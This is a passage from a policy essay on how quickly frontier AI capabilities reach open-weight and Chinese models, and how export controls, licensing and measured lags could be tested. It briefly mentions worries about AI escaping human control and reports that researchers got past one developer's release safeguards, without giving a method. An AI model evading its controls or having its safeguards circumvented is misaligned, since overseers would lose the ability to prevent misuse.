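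The two statements concern the same kind of capability in the same period. They are compatible if the power is meant to delay misuse, but not if it is meant to prevent misuse altogether. Amodei's proposal doesn't require permanent prevention, and he would not rely on licensing alone. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes passages from the essay that support pre-release testing and export controls on chips. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains why the combination makes sense. Developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so export controls have to apply at an earlier point.

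This answer makes the benefit of licensing depend on the chip controls, whose effect is uncertain. If the controls add little delay, licensing protects the public for only a few months.

Toner suggests another reason for the mismatch. She suspects that many advocates of nonproliferation talk about hackers and terrorists because those fears sound respectable, when they are at least as worried about AI escaping human control. Someone who expects AI to escape control within a few years may need only a short delay, but guarding against misuse requires a much longer one, because criminals will still be there in five years. Toner thinks using misuse as a "fig leaf" makes these advocates less credible.

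Graylin and Rosenwasser combine the opposite views: they think denial fails, and they want stricter review of models at home. That review cannot keep dangerous abilities from criminals if Chinese equivalents are as close as they say. It could still protect children, make companies liable for harm and increase public trust, which are mostly their aims.

But they also suggest that China's reviews already supply the caution that American companies were waiting for. Chinese law requires a security assessment before a company offers a generative AI service to the public, yet the weights of GLM-5.3 still reached the internet. Anthropic adds that, as of last year, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. China's regulation of AI is not evidence that the country screens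 out the dangers an American licence would target.

### Relying on a buffer while opposing what creates it

Toner accepts that something has to create the adaptation buffer. This is consistent with the rest of her argument because she objects to indefinite containment, not to all restriction.

Someone who prefers preparation to restriction may run into a conflict by assuming that the buffer will exist anyway. The assumption can be reasonable, because companies keep their best models closed to make money, so a buffer of several months can exist without any law requiring it. But it lasts only as long as the leading companies keep their best models closed. In mid-2024, Meta's open Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, and the buffer for its abilities was close to zero. Someone who wants companies to publish frontier models on release can't also count on a buffer of several months.

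Lambert comes close to this conflict when he argues that the world would have been "more or less fine" had Mythos become an open-weight model in April. His evidence dates from after the defenders' head start, so it was produced under a different policy from the one he is judging. His conclusion therefore needs a further premise, that the preparation made little difference. He notes that a working exploit is only one step in an attack, but that is a reason to expect less damage from any open release, whether in April or in August. It doesn't show how much the patches made in between helped.

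Anthropic also put the buffer it had created at risk. On 2 June it wrote that a general release of Mythos-level abilities would need very strong safeguards, which no developer it knew of had yet built. Only a week later, it released Fable 5 to the public. The company evidently believed its safeguards were now good enough, but Amazon's researchers soon got past them. The buffer survived because the model was closed and Anthropic could withdraw it.

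### The speed each position needs

Most of the positions depend mainly on one or two lags, so a person can consistently support several. For example, someone could favour chip controls to slow Chinese laboratories and still prepare for American open models to spread hacking skills within months.

Other combinations are much harder to defend. Anyone who thinks Chinese laboratories could keep up without any American chips or models should expect them to overtake American ones during a long pause that only the United States observes. That person also shouldn't expect an American licence to keep a dangerous ability out of criminals' hands for long, unless Chinese laboratories stop publishing.

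In the table, "any" means the position holds at any speed for that group. The last column gives one value that would make the position fail.

| Position | Open models | Foreign laboratories | Small actors | Value that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls can hold a long lead | Any | At least a year behind once governments stop the leaks | Any | Chinese laboratories stay within six months after the leaks stop |
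| Denial fails | Good substitutes within months | Months behind, even without American chips or models | Any | Chinese laboratories fall two years behind after the leaks stop |
| One more open release adds little risk | Another open equivalent within weeks | Any, if someone else publishes | Any | No other open equivalent of a dangerous model for a year |
| Licensing limits misuse | Behind for as long as defences take | The same, if they publish their models | Unable to build an equivalent themselves | An open equivalent after four months, when defences take years |
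| Society can adapt during the buffer | Behind for long enough to install the main defences | The same, if they publish their models | No access before open models arrive | An open equivalent within two weeks |
| Misuse takes much more than a model | Any | Any | Slow to turn access into mass harm | Small groups cause mass harm within weeks of getting a model |
| Stop the frontier, leave open weights alone | Unable to automate AI research | The same, if exempt | Any | Open models can automate AI research within a year |
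| One country can pause for a year and keep its lead | Any | More than a year to pass the paused models | Any | Chinese laboratories pass them after four months |
| A treaty can hold for a decade | Below the danger level throughout | More than a decade to succeed in secret | More than a decade to train a forbidden system | A secret project needs only three years |

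## What evidence would settle the speed of spread

The two sides could agree now on what would change their minds, and the simplest test would be a date. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, led Raschka's comparison on 3 December with 368 points on the Progress Index, while the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337. Each estimate of the lag implies a date by which an open or Chinese model should reach 368.

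| Lag | Where the figure comes from | Equal of Fable 5.2 due |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Epoch AI's average for general ability in early 2026 | March 2027 |
| 6–7 months | Epoch AI's October estimate for hacking | May or June 2027 |
| 12–24 months | The lead over China that Anthropic hopes for by 2028 | November 2027 to November 2028 |

The first two figures are backward lags, so they give the right date only if open models improve as fast as closed ones. In June, Fable 5 became the first closed model to reach 323 points, and no closed model reached 337 until September. Closed models thus gained between 31 and 45 points from June to November. At that rate, an open model at 337 in early November would reach 368 between February and April 2027. At half that rate, it would get there between June and September.

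The sides would also have to agree on an index in advance. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) fitted a line to the shrinking gap on one Artificial Analysis index, and the line reached zero on that date. Dborin didn't trust this projection, because the average gap across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. Most of the apparent catching up was in coding, where the gap had fallen from 15 months to one or two. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on the Progress Index, a different index from the same firm.

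The test also needs to measure two delays. The first ends when a developer in any country publishes the weights of an equal model. The second ends when a Chinese developer has an equal model, open or closed. An American open model could end the first delay, but that would not be evidence about export controls.

### When a short lag counts against export controls

Anthropic's forecast of a 12-to-24-month lead assumes that governments stop the leaks. So far the United States has acted mainly on offshore rental, and existing data centres have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. If a Chinese model equals Fable 5.2 in March 2027, its developer will have done most of the work before that deadline, so supporters of the controls could fairly say that nobody had tried their policy yet.

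They could keep saying so indefinitely unless they define enforcement beforehand. For example, they might agree to count the policy as enforced once smuggled chips fall below 1% of American output, detected distillation falls by 90%, and Chinese developers rent no more than a set amount of computing power abroad. If Chinese developers still matched the next frontier model within six months of its release, the forecast would be wrong.

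If governments never meet those conditions, the forecast stays untested, but a policy that works only with enforcement nobody can achieve is still not much use to them. Supporters should therefore also name a date by which they expect the conditions to hold.

### How many releases it takes

A single measured lag would not settle much about the speed of spread, because the lags vary widely. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. The five launch-day lags that Raschka lists range from 64 to 175 days, with a standard deviation of about 46 days.

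That scatter determines how small a change anyone can detect. If lags have a standard deviation of *σ* months, the difference between the averages of *n* releases before a policy and *n* after it has a standard error of *σ*√(2/*n*). For a change of *δ* months to stand out by two standard errors, the comparison needs

*n* = 8*σ*² / *δ*²

releases on each side. With *σ* at 1.5, a three-month change needs two releases on each side, and a one-month change needs 18. Two is optimistic, since five lags are a poor guide to the true scatter and the same few companies make most of the models. Only about half a dozen open releases came near the frontier in 2026, so 18 would take about three years before the policy and three more after it. A jump from four months to a year would be visible fairly soon. A drift from four months to five would probably not be visible before it had stopped mattering.

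### Unpublished tests for open and closed models alike

Existing studies disagree partly because developers can train for public benchmarks. An evaluator could avoid this problem by writing new tests, keeping them secret, and giving them to every major model with the same tools and budget. AISI already does something close to this for hacking. If open models were less than six months behind on such tests, that would support the view that capabilities spread fast. If they were more than a year behind, that would suggest public benchmarks have overstated their abilities, and that licences and preparation both have more time to work than most people think.

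Test questions are harder to keep secret when the model is closed, because an evaluator can run an open model on its own machines but usually has to send its questions to a closed model's developer. *How far behind are open models* warns that OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, a private mathematics test, and that other companies' servers had received parts of the ARC puzzles. Either could have raised closed models' scores and made open models look further behind than they were. A winner's curse can also exaggerate the gap, because the first model to cross a threshold is often one that got lucky, and closed models get more chances to be lucky when evaluators test more of them. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of open models and thinks it slightly underrated them, which would also make the gap look longer.

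Benchmarks on unusual subjects help measure how fast capabilities spread, because few developers will have trained for them. Epoch AI, for example, tests whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs. Scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open models trailed by about seven months.

### Lags before and after a block on distillation

Stopping distillation could lengthen a six-month lag to about 13 months or leave it unchanged, depending on how much distillation now helps. A few model releases would be enough to distinguish these outcomes, provided distillation really has stopped.

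A laboratory could make the comparison sharper by protecting some skills and not others. Suppose Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the answers about hacking that a rival tried to collect, but left answers about mathematics alone. If followers then fell further behind in hacking but not in mathematics, the likely cause would be the loss of distillation, since a general shortage of chips or money would have slowed them in both. That result would favour Anthropic's account of why the lag is short. If the lag in hacking did not change, that would favour Lambert's.

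Substitution is the most likely problem with this test, since a developer can switch to another company's model, as Zhipu did, or buy records from a reseller. A developer may also have stored enough answers for its next model. The laboratory would need to publish the date of the block and the amount of distillation it still detects, and ideally its competitors would block at the same time. Even then, any effect would appear only in models that began post-training after the stored data ran out or became outdated.

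### Lags before and after a change in chip supply

The November rule on remote access could serve as an experiment. A developer that loses its rented chips in February 2027 may already have a finished model ready to release, and developing a new one takes months of experiments, training and testing. Models released in spring 2027 will therefore provide little evidence of the rule's effect. It will probably be more useful to compare models released up to about the middle of 2027 with those released from late 2027 on.

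If Chinese developers fall several months further behind in the later period, supporters of controls will have their best evidence so far. If the lag stays the same even though the developers did lose the chips, there will be much stronger evidence that Chinese laboratories can manage without American hardware.

Several other things will change in the same months. H200 sales could replace some of the lost computing power. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicted that Chinese open-weight laboratories might run short of money as early as late 2026, and that the effects would show in their models three to nine months later. The effects of a chip shortage would show at almost exactly the same time. The price of renting a chip in China might help distinguish the two causes, because it should rise if chips are scarce and fall if customers have run out of money. Researchers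 could also check whether the companies that relied most on foreign data centres fall behind the most. If all companies fall behind equally, the rule is probably not the reason.

### Small teams with fixed budgets

Lag studies compare large companies, so they provide little evidence about how fast a fixed capability gets cheaper. Paying people to reproduce a capability would measure this more directly. A funder could give ten teams $1 million each to match a particular 2024 model on an agreed test, then repeat the exercise each year with new teams. Allowing only half the teams to use other models' outputs would also show how much distillation helps.

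The yearly drop in cost would measure efficiency gains, for which published estimates now range from about threefold to 60-fold. A tenfold drop would be bad for compute thresholds and any treaty, while a drop of less than twofold would suggest that a treaty could last for more than a decade.

The results would depend on the teams' skill as much as their budgets, so ten teams may be too few. Teams barred from distillation would still train on web pages containing text written by other models. The funder would have to decide whether a team may start from an open model, as a real small group would. Nobody should pay ten teams to reproduce help with bioweapons, so they would have to reproduce a harmless capability instead, and its cost might fall at a different rate. Results from million-dollar training runs also may not carry over to billion-dollar ones.

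In a smaller version, a trusted team could take filtered releases such as Kimi K3.1 Pro and measure how much it costs to restore the missing hacking skill.

### Incidents after an open release

Lambert described the warnings about open models as "a falsifiable prediction" that the models would soon cause substantial harm of a kind AI had not caused before. Testing it requires an estimate of how much harm would have happened anyway. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* cites the security company CrowdStrike, which counted 89% more attacks by AI-using groups in 2025 than in 2024, mostly using existing techniques. If that growth continued at the same rate, the monthly count would rise 37% every six months. Anyone who compared attacks before and after a model's release without accounting for this trend would wrongly attribute the increase to the model.

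Counts of AI-driven attacks are weak evidence. OECD's *AI Cybersecurity Tools Pose Imminent Global Risk, Prompting Regulatory and Insurance Shifts* (2026) recorded on 1 July that no major AI-driven cyberattack had happened, but the entry is an AI-generated summary of press coverage. Reporters miss attacks that victims hide, and they seldom know which model an attacker used. Large losses can also be mistaken for evidence of AI-driven attacks. In late October hackers were suspected of stealing billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but Lambert points out that the industry had a long history of such thefts before AI could help.

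A forecast can serve as a baseline. In April 2026, two weeks after the announcement of Mythos Preview, Sempere (2026) reported that forecasters at Sentinel, a group that monitors global risks, saw a 14% chance of a cyberattack or campaign causing more than $15 billion in damage within a year. They mentioned the email worms of the early 2000s as precedents. Such an event would be much stronger evidence than a year without one. If a worried forecaster had said 40% and a relaxed one 5%, an attack on that scale should shift the odds between them eightfold towards the worried one, while a year without one should shift them only about 1.6-fold towards the relaxed one.

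Smaller and more frequent events would give an answer sooner. Researchers could record how many days pass between the publication of a security fix and the first real attack on the flaw. They could then compare programs that GLM-5.3 can exploit, such as Firefox, with programs it has failed to exploit, such as Chrome. If the time shrank only for the first group after August 2026, open models would be a likely cause. Faster attacks on both groups would suggest closed models, better tools or more criminals. Defenders could spoil the comparison by speeding up updates for the programs most at risk.

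### Hidden, withheld and filtered models

Measurements of spread that rely on release dates miss the models that companies keep private. To include these models, each company could run the agreed tests on a model when it finishes training and deposit the sealed results with a public institute, which would publish them a year later. American companies that already give the government early access could do this easily. Chinese companies would have less reason to take part, and without them the comparison would use the dates American models finished training but the dates Chinese models were released.

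If nobody has published an open model equal to Fable 5.2 by November 2027, that result will also be ambiguous. Chinese developers may have been unable to build one, they may have built one and sold access to it instead, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max, or Beijing may have stopped them from publishing it. Small groups would still be waiting for one in all three cases, but only the first would support the case for chip controls. A filtered model can also equal Fable 5.2 on a general index while remaining much worse at hacking, so the test needs separate dates for general ability and for each dangerous ability.

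### What forecasters expect

In most published forecasts, the lag stays well under two years, though many date from the spring or summer of 2026 and some had very few participants. In April, Sentinel's forecasters gave an average date of 15 December 2026 for an open model with Mythos-level capabilities, with a 90% range from May 2026 to May 2028. Kimi K3.1 Pro probably passed that level of general ability on 4 November, about six weeks before the average date. Later in the year, the forecasters gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would score at least 160 on Epoch's index, roughly Fable 5's level, by March 2027. One of them said the trend pointed that way but a physical shortage of chips could break it.

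Manifold's *Delay from the best "closed-source" model release to it being reproduced* is a market on the backward lag in 2027. In spring 2026 its expected lag was 9.3 months, with a 50% chance of more than six and a 26% chance of more than twelve. Only two people seem to have traded, so these numbers are close to private opinions. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote the question in 2024, when he thought open models had been about two years behind closed ones ever since GPT-2.

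Forecasters are more doubtful that followers will take the lead. In spring 2026, the price on Polymarket's thinly traded *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31?* implied an 8% chance. But Hugging Face's CEO, Clément Delangue, said in August that China could overtake the United States at the frontier as early as the end of the year, according to 凤凰网's *倒计时开始！Hugging Face CEO发声：中国AI今年年底超过美国* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro was 31 points behind in early December, so overtaking by year-end would take a very sudden change.

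FutureSearch's *Will an open-weight LLM be the single top-ranked/'best' model* (2026) gave a 35–45% chance that an open model would reach first place on a major index in 2027, but only a 13% chance that it would hold first place for a quarter of the year. A typical leader keeps first place for about seven weeks, so an open model would have to take it about twice to hold it that long. FutureSearch treated GLM-5.2 as the best open model, so its forecast did not account for Kimi K3.

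The wording of a forecasting question can decide its answer. Metaculus' *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027?* (2026) resolved yes, an outcome its 37 forecasters had given an 81% chance, but the best models on Raschka's scale were still American. To be useful for policy, a question has to specify the index, the score and whether the weights must be public.

We can't learn much about export controls from these forecasts, because the forecasters didn't say what enforcement they assumed. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, compute is decisive, but China steals American secrets and stays three to six months behind through 2028. Anthropic expects a lead several times as long if the theft stops. To find out whether forecasters believe that, we could ask them how far behind China will be in 2028 if the agreed enforcement happens, and how far if it doesn't.

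### What measurements cannot settle

Even if every one of these tests worked, people could still disagree about whether to allow open releases. Suppose everyone agreed that open models trail closed ones by five months and that each release leads to a few hundred extra break-ins at hospitals and small companies. Those estimates would inform the decision, but someone would still have to weigh the break-ins against cheaper software, medical records kept private and research that closed models don't permit, and most of the people who benefit are not the ones who get hacked.

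Concentrated power is harder still, because people can agree on how long the lag is and disagree about whether that is good. A two-year lag would give defenders plenty of time, but for those two years only a few companies, and the governments with authority over them, would have the strongest AI. Measuring the lag more precisely won't settle whether it should be longer or shorter, because that depends on whether someone fears terrorists or governments more.

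Governments also have to act before the answers arrive, the last of which is due in November 2028. If the length of task that models can handle kept doubling every 3.6 months until then, it would have grown about a hundredfold, and a policy chosen for the models of 2026 might no longer matter, so waiting is also a policy decision. Someone could reasonably worry more about mistakes that nobody can undo, and publishing a model's weights is the clearest example. But a lost foreign market may not come back either, and licensing offices tend to stay open after the reason for them has gone.

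A government could still make its policy depend on the tests. It might tighten chip controls now and commit to reviewing them if a Chinese developer matches a new frontier model within six months of full enforcement. It could also write a licensing law that expires unless the measured lag is long enough for defenders to use. Such terms would not resolve disagreements about values, but each side would have to say in advance how fast it thinks capabilities spread.
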